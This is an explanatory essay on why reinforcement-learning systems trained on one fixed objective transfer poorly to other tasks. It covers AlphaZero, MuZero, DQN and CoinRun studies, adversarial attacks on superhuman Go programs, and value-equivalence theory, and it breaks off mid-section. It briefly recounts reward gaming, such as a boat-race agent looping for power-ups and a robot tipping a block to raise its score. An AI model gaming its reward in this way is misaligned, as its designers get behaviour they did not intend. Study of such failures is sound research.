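# Why systems trained on one fixed objective do not transfer to other tasks, and what this limits about general intelligence

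## What is a fixed objective, and why is it thought to limit a machine?

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, programmers choose a quantity called the objective function instead of writing out a program's behaviour rule by rule. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the program to make that quantity as large or as small as possible. For a program that sorts photographs, the quantity might be the share it labels correctly, and for one that plays chess, it is the result of the game. The objective is called fixed because people choose it before training begins and nothing the program learns can change it.

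In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go. In the years around that match, several researchers argued that fixed objectives limit what such programs can become. A program trained to win at Go cannot play chess. Most of what people do has no score, so training seems to have nothing to maximise. These observations make it easy to doubt that such methods could ever lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the range of a human mind.

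### Learning from a score

The game-playing programs relied on reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step the learner, called the agent, receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. Its surroundings respond with a new state and a number, called the reward. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to try different actions and find out which lead to reward, which often comes much later.

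In chess the state is the position on the board and an action is a legal move. The reward is 0 after every move until the last, when the agent gets +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. An agent that also gets small rewards for captures, such as taking the opponent's queen, may learn to capture pieces even when that loses the game.

What the agent learns to maximise is the total reward, not the next one. In a game that ends, the total can be a plain sum. Many tasks never end, and the sum could then grow without limit, so designers shrink later rewards by a discount, a number γ between 0 and 1:

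G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a chess win on the agent's 20th move is worth about 0.83 and a win on its 40th about 0.68, so training favours quick wins. If γ is 1, both wins are worth the same. The discount is therefore part of the objective, and people choose it.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or more adjustable numbers called weights. A value function estimates the total future reward to expect from a state or an action. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and a policy wins 50% of its games from some position, draws 30% and loses 20%, the value of that position is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Chess needs such estimates because the actual reward comes only at the end of the game, so on move 12 the agent has nothing else to guide its choice.

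For a concrete case, take AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by self-play, that is, by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the quantity that its training makes as small as possible:

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of a game (+1, 0 or −1) and v is the result the network predicted from a given position. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations; π is the set of move probabilities the search produces, and p is the set the network gives without searching. The last term keeps the weights, θ, from growing too large. Training thus pushes the network to predict who will win and to estimate immediately the move probabilities that the search takes longer to find. The formula contains nothing specific to chess. Chess affects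 training through its rules, which determine the legal moves and the value of z, and through the positions the network is trained on.

Those positions are its training distribution, the range of situations and tasks a system is trained on. A chess program that learns by self-play trains only on positions that come up in its own games. Positions that only a very eccentric opponent would bring about may rarely appear in those games, and positions from games other than chess never do.

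### Algorithm, network and objective

People who call a system "general" or "narrow" don't always say whether they mean its learning algorithm, its trained network or its objective. One of these can be general while another is narrow.

The learning algorithm is the procedure that turns experience into weights. AlphaZero's was general in that Silver and colleagues used the same settings and network design for chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. But they trained "a separate instance" for each game, so the statement that AlphaZero plays three games refers to three networks that each play one.

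The same gap had appeared earlier with Atari video games. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), a critique of neural networks from a cognitive science perspective, describes DQN, a 2015 system that used the same design and settings for 49 games. It reached human level or better on 29 of them. But its makers trained a new network for each game, so each network had to learn both to see and to play from scratch.

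An objective can be fixed without being narrow. "Win this game of chess" is both fixed and narrow. "Score as many points as possible in whichever of these fifty games comes up" is just as fixed, but a network has to be able to play all fifty games to do well on it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are first trained on the fixed objective of predicting the next piece of a text, and the texts cover nearly everything people write about.

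Transfer means that learning one task helps with another, and researchers measure it in two ways. Zero-shot transfer is performance on a new task with no further training, while fine-tuning is further training of an already trained system on the new task. A network that fails completely at a new game without further training might still learn it faster than an untrained network would, which would count as a failure of zero-shot transfer but a success for fine-tuning. In early 2018, reinforcement learning looked weak on both measures. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, wrote that one could fine-tune a DQN on a second Atari game, but that this was not guaranteed to help and people in the field did not usually expect it to. In image recognition, by contrast, networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, gave other vision projects an excellent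 start.

### The argument of 2016 to 2018

KDnuggets' *The Hard Problems AI Can't (Yet) Touch* is an early and unusually clear version of the argument. Zachary Lipton wrote the essay as a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, within months of AlphaGo's victory. Lipton observed that programs could transcribe speech and play Go at human level or above, while personal assistants, conversation programs and medical decision-making had made little headway. Lipton's explanation was that AI had succeeded where people could state the objective and agree on it, such as the share of images classified correctly, closeness to a reference translation, or winning a game.

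Lipton's essay argues that no one can specify such an objective for a doctor. It would have to set how many years of life a leg is worth and how much revenue should count against a patient's health. (If a life had infinite value, the essay points out, doctors should see every patient for free.) The right trade-off may also change from one patient to the next. Conversation is no easier, since a program that maximises engagement may turn out to do it by trolling. Yet the approach, Lipton wrote, "requires well-formed objectives that are determined a priori". Researchers in other fields can track their progress with agreed measures such as test accuracy and chess ratings, but those working on general AI might lack even that. Lipton hedged these claims, partly through the "yet" in the title, and said only that no one could name these objectives at present.

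Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) made the case for general readers. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would transfer easily, because games are "a very, very unusual thing". The article contrasted chess, where a win, draw or loss scores +1, 0 or −1, with a self-driving car, which has to deliver its passenger promptly, obey the law and give proper weight to human life under uncertainty. These goals are hard to express as a number, because a system may satisfy the number without doing what its designers intended.

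Domingos gave the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew in less than a day. Tay was meant to engage people, and according to Domingos, racist insults proved the best way to do so. The article does not explain how Tay learned, so the story is better evidence that engagement is a bad goal than that training produced the insults by maximising engagement. Irpan gave stronger examples. In a boat-racing game, the designers gave points for passing checkpoints and collecting power-ups, and the agent learned to collect power-ups forever instead of finishing the race. Another group wanted a simulated robot to stack one Lego block on another and rewarded it for the height of the block's bottom face. The robot learned to tip the block over. In both cases training raised the objective, but the objective was not quite what the designers wanted.

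Much of the Quanta Magazine article is about issues other than objectives. Noam Brown, who built poker programs, stressed that most real interactions between people involve hidden information. Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms, pointed out that the famous results all came from worlds a computer can simulate perfectly. Irpan listed several features that make a problem suitable for reinforcement learning, including nearly unlimited experience, the chance of self-play and a clean reward that the agent cannot game. Go and chess have all of these features, so neither success at those games nor slow progress elsewhere is enough to show that the clean reward was what mattered.

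Not everyone in 2018 thought the line between games and real life was permanent. Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, expected engineers to frame more and more problems as games. Protein folding had already been made into one. Since 2008, people had been playing Foldit, an online game that scores them on the stability of the protein structures they build.

### Three claims inside the argument

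The argument contains three claims, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others:

1. A fixed objective prevents transfer.
2. Narrow training prevents transfer.
3. Life supplies no objective to train on.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* makes the best early case that a fixed objective limits a machine. Its example is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops across moving ice floes to build an igloo. Suppose someone asks you to play for the lowest possible score, touch every floe exactly once, beat a friend by so little that the friend is not embarrassed, or teach the friend the game. A person who knows Frostbite can take up any of these immediately. A DQN trained to maximise the score cannot, and would need substantial retraining for each. This is a thought experiment, but it suggests that training kept what helped the score, while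 the new goals need something different.

The same example also fits the claim about narrow training. A reviewer of the paper objected that the human player brings years of experience with other problems while the DQN starts from scratch, so the two are not really doing the same task. The paper agreed and said that machines should face the kind of learning problem people face. On this reading, the problem is training on a single game, and the fixed score may be harmless. Irpan similarly thought that an Atari network fails at other Atari games because nobody trained it to play them. Training on a wide range of environments should in principle fix this, though Irpan thought the methods of the day were too weak for a really diverse range. That same month, DeepMind released IMPALA, which gave a hint that the methods might improve. It learned 57 Atari games and, as Quanta Magazine reported, seemed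 to get better at some by practicing others.

Telling the two claims apart requires varying the breadth of training while keeping the objective fixed. If a system trained very broadly on one fixed objective can handle new tasks, then a fixed objective alone does not prevent transfer. If it cannot, the fixed objective may be the reason, but other explanations would also remain possible.

A machine could transfer its skills very well and still lack a definition of what a good doctor does, so whether life supplies an objective is a separate question from whether skills transfer. The claim that life supplies no objective may mean that nobody has yet managed to write one down, which is Lipton's version. It may also mean, more strongly, that there is none to write down, because people want things that no single number can rank. The reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal amounts to maximising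 the expected total of some reward, conflicts with this stronger reading. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts that hypothesis among the assumptions that the field ought to re-examine.

### What "general intelligence" means

How much these claims matter for general intelligence depends on how the term is defined, and there is no agreed definition. *The limits of machine intelligence* (Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, 2019) offers a serviceable working one: the capacity to apply the same set of mental abilities to many different kinds of task. Those should include tasks the system did not meet in training. According to the history of the term in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), an early book on AGI already called for systems that could learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were built.

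*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. It also describes the 2023 dispute over whether an early frontier model showed "sparks" of AGI, in which people largely agreed on what the model had done but not on whether it counted.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) separates definitions of general intelligence based on what a system can do from those based on what it can learn to do. OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is of the first kind, so a system could meet it by training on every such job, with no transfer between them. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new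 skills. By that standard, a system that needs full retraining for every task does badly, however many tasks it has mastered.

Many definitions of general intelligence compare machines with people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, and scores OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and its GPT-5 at 57%. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also use ten areas, but they propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school and plotting its strengths and weaknesses as a profile.

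Goldfeder and colleagues reject this standard, arguing that people are specialists in what evolution required of them and cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, since an ordinary computer plays far better. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of any of these, so people can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems. If they are right, it would be unreasonable to demand that a machine transfer its skill to every conceivable task, since no person can. Going from Go to chess is a much smaller demand, and people do it all the time.

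## How narrow were the systems that beat human champions?

AlphaGo was the first in a line of DeepMind programs, most of them built for games, and for a while each needed less built-in knowledge than the one before. Most of what DeepMind reused from one program to the next was design: the search method, the type of network and the training procedure. It trained new weights for each game, so skill at one game did not help in learning another.

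### What DeepMind reused and what it rebuilt

AlphaGo trained on millions of positions from human games before it faced Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, started with random moves and the rules of Go. Quanta Magazine reported that it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero followed two months later and added chess and shogi.

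To turn AlphaGo Zero into AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues had to remove some features that suited only Go. A Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero turned every training position into eight. That doesn't work in chess, where pawns move in only one direction. AlphaGo Zero also estimated the probability of winning, which did not account for draws, so AlphaZero estimated the expected result instead. Silver and colleagues still varied one setting by game. They scaled the random noise, which makes the program try unusual moves, to the typical number of legal moves.

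The search needed no such changes. These programs look ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which examines promising moves more often than poor ones. It starts from the current position, follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, and asks the network how good that position is. It then adds the answer to the average for every move along the way. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the rule for choosing which move to follow. Slightly simplified, it is the move with the largest value of

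Q + 1.25 · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found for the move so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is the probability the network gives the move. N is the number of visits to all moves from this position, and n is the number of visits to the move itself. If N is 100, a favourite with Q = 0.5, P = 0.6 and 60 visits scores about 0.62, while a neglected move with Q = 0.45, P = 0.3 and 9 visits scores about 0.83, so the search looks at the neglected move next. After 800 rounds of this, AlphaZero plays the most visited move when it is in a match.

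Silver and colleagues redesigned how the network represents positions and moves for each game. The Go network takes in a position as 17 grids of 19 by 19 points, most of which mark where each side's stones are now and were in the last few turns. The chess network takes in 119 grids of 8 by 8, with separate ones for each type of piece and for rules such as castling, and the shogi network takes in 362 grids of 9 by 9. The Go network outputs probabilities for 362 moves (one for each point, plus passing), the chess network for 4,672 and the shogi network for 11,259.

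A Go network fails at chess partly for a reason unrelated to its objective. A chess position doesn't fit its input, and none of its 362 outputs represents a chess move. The network would fail even if its training had taught it a lot about board games, so the most famous example of failed transfer is a poor test of whether a fixed objective prevents transfer.

AlphaZero used a separate network for each game, and each started from random weights. Training took 44 million games of self-play for chess, 24 million for shogi and 21 million for Go. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after only four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games. Its chess training did not reduce the number of shogi games it needed, whereas a person who plays one has a good start on the other.

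MuZero (Schrittwieser et al.) searches without using the game's rules. AlphaZero's search had used them to work out the position after a move, exclude illegal moves and recognise a finished game. MuZero replaces them with a learned network. One part turns the board or screen into a set of numbers, a second predicts how those numbers change after an action and what reward follows, and a third estimates the value and the likely best moves. The network is trained to make these predictions accurate, but the numbers don't have to describe the board. MuZero is still given the list of legal moves for the current position in the game.

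With this design, MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari games. Its median score was 2,041%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. It scored below the human tester in six of the 57 games and scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a new network for each game, so "MuZero" refers to at least 60 networks. The one trained on *Frostbite*, the igloo-building game, scored about 146 times as much as the human, but the researchers did not test whether it could play for the lowest score instead or touch each ice floe exactly once.

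Two later DeepMind systems, AlphaStar and AlphaFold, are often listed with these. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a war game with hidden information, and in 2019 it reached Grandmaster, the game's top league for human players. To build it, DeepMind went back to starting from human games, dropped tree search and trained a separate agent for each of the game's three armies. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. The version that won the field's main prediction contest in 2020 learned mainly from structures already measured in laboratories. It did not use self-play or reinforcement learning, although Quanta Magazine had reported in 2018 that DeepMind hoped AlphaZero's techniques would help with this problem.

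| | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | AlphaZero (2017) | MuZero (2019) | AlphaStar (2019) | AlphaFold (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Built in | Built in | Built in for each game | Learned, apart from current legal moves | No built-in model of the game | No game |
| Input and action encoding | Go board and hand-designed features; Go moves | Go board; Go moves | Redesigned for each game | Redesigned for each board game; screen images and 18 actions for Atari | Units and map; commands to units | Amino acid sequences; positions of atoms |
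| Search | Tree search | Tree search | Tree search | Tree search in a learned model | None | None |
| Data | Human games, then self-play | Self-play | Self-play, new for each game | Its own play, new for each game | Human games, then play within a group of agents | Measured protein structures |
| Score | Win or loss | Win or loss | Win, draw or loss | Game result or Atari points | Mainly the game result | Closeness to the measured structure |
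| Weights | Go only | Go only, from scratch | Separate for each game | Separate for each game | Separate for each army | Proteins only |

### Small changes to a familiar game

A better test of transfer changes a game slightly but keeps the network's inputs and outputs the same. Atari games are convenient because many came with alternative modes, made for human players. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN, the Atari system from 2015, on the standard mode of four games. They then tested the networks on nine altered modes without further training.

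In Freeway, the player scores each time a chicken crosses a road full of traffic. One altered mode has the same graphics, but some of the cars speed up and slow down. The agent trained on the standard mode scored 15.8 there, while an agent trained on the altered mode for the same number of screen frames scored 29.9. Going up and avoiding the cars works well in both modes, so the standard agent had evidently learned something more specific. In two other modes, with buses and heavier traffic, its score rose at first as its standard training continued, then fell. This is overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on its training material by learning details that don't hold elsewhere.

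Farebrother and colleagues then tried two common remedies. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, so that the network cannot rely on just a few. L2 regularisation penalises large weights, as the last term of AlphaZero's training formula does. Together they raised the score in the altered Freeway mode, without training in that mode, from 15.8 to 20.6, but lowered it in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks. They helped much more when the network could keep learning. The table gives average scores over five runs. The last two columns each involve 100 million frames in total.

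| Altered mode | Trained on standard mode only (50 million frames) | Trained on altered mode only (50 million) | Trained on altered mode only (100 million) | Regularised on standard mode, then fine-tuned on altered mode (50 + 50 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 | 32.8 | 32.2 |
| Space Invaders, shields move | 258.9 | 753.6 | 979.7 | 1,033.5 |
| Breakout, bricks hidden | 43.4 | 67.6 | 55.2 | 96.1 |
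| Hero, starts at level 5 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 | 5,026.8 | 4,104.6 |

In eight of the nine altered modes, the fine-tuned network beat a network trained only on that mode for 50 million frames. A network can therefore be worth fine-tuning even if it fails at zero-shot transfer.

These results come from one algorithm and four games, and the runs of Hero varied greatly. They also don't cover transfer between different games. But they are evidence against the simple claim that skills fail to transfer because the objective doesn't suit the new task. In Freeway, the chicken scores by crossing the road in every mode, so the agent's objective suited the altered traffic as well as the original, yet its skill did not carry over.

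In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Witty, Lee and colleagues made even smaller changes. They rebuilt Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man in which the player earns points by moving along each line segment for the first time while avoiding five enemies. In their opening example, they filled in one segment before play began. This put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, yet its reward fell to about a tenth.

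That example covers only one game from one starting state, but wider tests gave similar results. Witty and colleagues distinguished three kinds of state: those the agent's own policy reaches, those another policy would reach, and those that make sense under the rules but that no play could produce. A game that starts with a segment already filled in is in the third kind of state. Agents did particularly badly in such states when the researchers filled in several segments or moved the player's starting point, and they often stood still until an enemy caught them. These changes had not made the game much harder, since agents trained on boards with filled-in segments earned 77% of the normal reward and agents trained with random starting points earned 90%.

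The agent's value function estimated future reward about right in familiar states, with small errors in both directions, but too high in unfamiliar ones. It therefore predicted high reward in the same situations where the agent was about to fail. When Witty and colleagues made training more varied by starting each game with 50 random actions, the agent's reward in the altered games nearly doubled. Training longer on the standard game slightly reduced that reward.

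Both experiments used deep networks that learned from raw screen images, and another kind of system had already done better. In 2017, Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious tested Schema Networks on altered versions of Breakout, including one with a wall in front of the bricks. Their system learned cause-and-effect rules about objects, such as what happens when a ball meets a paddle, and could reuse those rules when the layout changed. Standard deep networks did much worse, though Schema Networks had the advantage of receiving the objects and their positions ready-made. Witty and colleagues cite this work as evidence that reinforcement learning can extend to unfamiliar states if it has a suitable description of the world. The result shows that a system trained to maximise its Breakout score can achieve some transfer, but not whether a network could find the objects by itself from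 the pixels.

### More levels, same score

If narrow practice caused the trouble in Amidar and Freeway, broader practice should reduce it even with the same objective. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They created CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and monsters, and collects a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could make as many as they wanted.

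Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and gave another group of agents a new level every time, about two million in all. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so those with more levels spent less time on each. They then tested the agents, without further training, on levels none of them had seen. They used two networks, a small one like DQN's and a deeper one that DeepMind developed for IMPALA, its system for playing many games. The figures are percentages of levels completed.

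| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 97.8 |
| No limit | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, the small network completed nearly all of them but failed a third of the new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the gap between training and new levels almost disappeared. The reward was a coin in every case, so the fixed objective cannot explain the difference between the rows. The choice of network also mattered, but only once the training levels were varied enough. The deeper network had no advantage at 100 levels but was far ahead at 4,000.

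The training needed a lot of variety. A person who has played ten levels of a game like this can usually manage the eleventh, while the small network still had a noticeable gap after thousands. In a second game, where the task was to get through random mazes, the success rate on new mazes was 68% after training on 1,000 mazes and reached 99% only with 128,000.

All of CoinRun's test levels came from the same generator as its training levels, so the experiment measured transfer to new levels of one game. It would take a different experiment to test whether training on many different games helps an agent play another one. It is also impossible to tell from a high score exactly what the agent learned. The coin was always at the far right, so agents that had learned to get the coin and agents that had learned to keep running right behaved the same way until later researchers moved the coin.

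### How superhuman Go programs lose

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a program that plays far better than any person can still have such gaps in its own game. It used KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public, which trains by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Self-play seems to rule out such gaps, since any weakness a program finds in itself becomes something its opponent can exploit.

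Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against KataGo, whose network stayed frozen, and could use that network during its search to predict KataGo's replies. It began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

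The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. Because these wins depended on the scoring rules, Wang and colleagues blocked the trick and trained again. The new adversary exploited a flaw in how KataGo evaluated the board. In Go, you capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not react until it was too late to save the stones.

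This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet the adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo in a normal game. The same attack worked on other leading Go programs without retraining, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

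The board, the rules and the reward for winning were the same as in KataGo's training, and only the opponent's style was new. This makes it the clearest case of a skill that depends on the training distribution rather than on the game as a whole. KataGo is still strong against ordinary opponents, who almost never create these positions. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because nobody can search for a human champion's blind spots by playing millions of games against a fixed copy of that person. Still, a novice can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation, which KataGo had no way to use.

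KataGo's developers responded by training it on such rings. From December 2022, they started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained them. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two of their own. The extra training worked well against the original adversary. But when they trained the adversary further, it learned to form a larger, longer ring and won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. It induced KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a place where the rule against repeating a position then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

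For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final version rarely lost to attacks it had practised against, but a new adversary using less than 5% of KataGo's computing power beat it in 81% of games at a moderate level of search. When KataGo searched eight times as much, that adversary won only 4%. The training made KataGo harder to beat, but an adversary from the last round, with more computing power, still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

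For the third repair, Tseng and colleagues changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might judge small groups correctly but fail on large rings. The team instead trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached professional strength but still lost 78% of its games to a ring attack adapted to it. This rules out convolution as the sole cause and leaves self-play as a likely one.

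Tseng and colleagues left open the possibility of repair. Defending against any one known attack took little computing, and in the arms race the search for new attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence. A faster way to generate varied attacks might therefore let a program practise against enough of them. Training against a pool of many different opponents might do the same.

KataGo has since moved to transformers. The Go analysis service AI Sensei reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that KataGo's new network gives significantly stronger analysis at the same speed and misreads complicated fights less often. These gains are in ordinary play, where Tseng and colleagues' transformer was also strong, so testing whether the new network can handle rings would require training another adversary specifically to beat it.

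## Why does a skill learned for one score stay with that task?

The failures in Freeway, Amidar and Go followed different kinds of change, and no single mechanism explains them all. At least four contribute: an agent's values mix the reward with everything else it has learned, its training discards whatever does not affect the score, its skill limits what it experiences, and later training damages earlier learning. A five-cell corridor can illustrate most of these.

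### Values are computed for one reward

The cells are numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. An agent starts in one of the three inner cells and moves one cell left or right at a time. The game ends when the agent reaches cell 1 or cell 5. Entering cell 5 earns a reward of 1, every other move earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

Moving right from cell 4 is worth 1, because the reward comes at once. From cell 3 the reward comes one move later, so moving right is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. From cell 2 it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In general:

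value of a move = its reward + 0.9 × value of the best move from the next cell

By the same rule, moving left is worth 0.81 from cell 4, 0.729 from cell 3 and 0 from cell 2, where it ends the game with no reward. Moving right is worth more than moving left in every cell, so the agent always moves right, and no policy could do better.

If the reward moves to cell 1, the old policy earns 0 from every inner cell, even though the layout and the effect of every move are unchanged. The agent's values did depend on the layout, since cell 3 has the value 0.9 because cell 5 is two moves away. But 0.9 is the distance and the reward already multiplied together, and the agent cannot separate them to replace the old reward with a new one. DQN chooses its moves by values of this kind, which is one reason a network trained for the highest score in Frostbite cannot simply switch to playing for the lowest.

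Further learning may not help. Suppose the agent keeps updating its values but always takes the move with the higher value. Each time it enters cell 5 and gets no reward, the value of that move falls, and the values of the moves leading there fall in turn. The value of moving right from cell 2 also shrinks, but it stays above 0, the stored value of moving left. So the agent always moves right from cell 2 and never finds the new reward one step to the left. Designers avoid this by making agents sometimes move at random.

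### Training keeps only what affects the score

The scoring rule stayed the same in Freeway and Amidar, so a changed reward can't explain what happened in those games. One possible explanation is that the networks had never learned the parts of the game that didn't affect their training score.

An agent with a model of its surroundings might be able to use it to plan for any reward, but MuZero's model predicts only rewards, values and likely moves. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) works out how much a model must get right if it is used only to compute values.

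They define a model as a prediction of the reward and the next state for every move. Take a policy, and take any function v that gives each state a number. For each state, the model then yields the quantity

expected value of [r + γ·v(s′)]

where the policy picks the move, r is the reward and s′ is the next state. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if they yield the same quantity for every policy and function in those sets. For planning with those policies and functions, either model is as good as the other.

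In the corridor, both end cells have a value of 0 because nothing happens after them. A model could therefore treat cells 1 and 5 as the same cell and still compute all the original values correctly, as long as it predicted a reward of 1 for moving right from cell 4 and 0 for moving left from cell 2. But it couldn't compute the values for a new reward that depends on which end the agent reaches. If the model only has to evaluate the policy "always move right", it can also predict that a move left leads to any cell, because that policy never moves left.

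Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions rules out more and more of these faulty models. If the sets include every policy and every function, only a perfect model is left. They also bound how much remains undetermined along the way. With |S| states, |A| actions, m policies and k functions (none of which is a mere combination of the others), and with the rewards known, the number of free quantities in the model is at most

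|S| × (|S||A| − mk)

For the corridor, this is 5 × (10 − mk). Even with five functions, "always right" alone leaves up to 25 quantities free, and adding "always left" reduces that to 0.

Grimm and colleagues present value equivalence as an advantage, because a network of limited size shouldn't waste capacity on details that don't affect its plans. That is sensible for an agent with one task. A later paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), shows that, under a modest smoothness assumption, reducing MuZero's training error also reduces a value-equivalence error for the policy MuZero follows while gathering data. The result doesn't guarantee this for other policies.

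He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, landing a simulated spacecraft, and playing Breakout. For every possible short series of moves, they compared the model's predicted reward with the actual reward. The errors were larger for moves the agent was less likely to make.

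He and colleagues then tested whether MuZero's learned model could support planning from scratch. Without guidance from the policy network, and with random play in place of the value estimates, search with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. In the pole task it partly worked, but much less well than search with the true rules. The model evidently works only for behaviour close to that which produced its training data. The researchers never changed the reward, but a model that can't support planning from scratch for the original reward is unlikely to do so for a new one. They used small tasks and plain MuZero, so models with other training objectives may do better.

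Networks without a model can miss information in a similar way. An agent in the corridor earns the full score by always moving right, whichever cell it is in, so training does not reward the network for telling the cells apart. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that happens to work during training instead of the one its designers intended. Moving right was also a shortcut in CoinRun.

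*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) tested how readily agents learn coincidences. In one task, a simulated arm throws a ball into a box. The researchers divided the possible states into three regions and multiplied the reward in some regions by random numbers, which differed for each starting position. Agents trained from a single starting position easily learned the random rewards. Agents trained from 100 starting positions had too much to memorise and mostly learned the real task instead.

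How much variety an agent needed depended on the task. In the ordinary version, without random rewards, five starting positions were enough for agents to hit boxes in new places. When Zhang and colleagues used five boxes and added a number to the input to mark the correct one, agents still overfitted with 100 starting positions.

### A skilled agent sees little of its world

Most kinds of machine learning use a dataset collected beforehand. A reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data, and as it gets better at its task, it makes fewer moves that don't lead to reward. An agent that starts from cell 3 of the corridor and moves right 95% of the time reaches cell 1 in only one game out of 362. In a 21-cell corridor, the same agent starting in the middle reaches the left end about once in six trillion games. Its network would learn nothing about that end, even if it retained everything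 it experienced.

He et al. saw signs of this narrowing in MuZero. The link between unlikely moves and large errors seemed to strengthen during training, possibly because the agents' behaviour became more predictable. Narrow experience also caused problems within a single task. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training made large errors about the better policies that the same agents adopted later. A search with such a model may miss a good policy because the model undervalues it.

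More exploration fills in some of the gaps, but Witty and colleagues point out that an agent could visit every state it can reach, store a separate value for each, and still not have generalised. It would have no stored value for a state that play never produces, such as one of their altered Amidar boards. But a network always produces some estimate for a new state, because it computes values from features that many states share. How good that estimate is depends on whether training made the network use the right features.

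### New training damages old skills

Training the agent on a second reward after the first doesn't fix this in the corridor. The agent learns to go left but loses its ability to go right, because the six values it stores, two for each inner cell, can't be correct for both positions of the reward.

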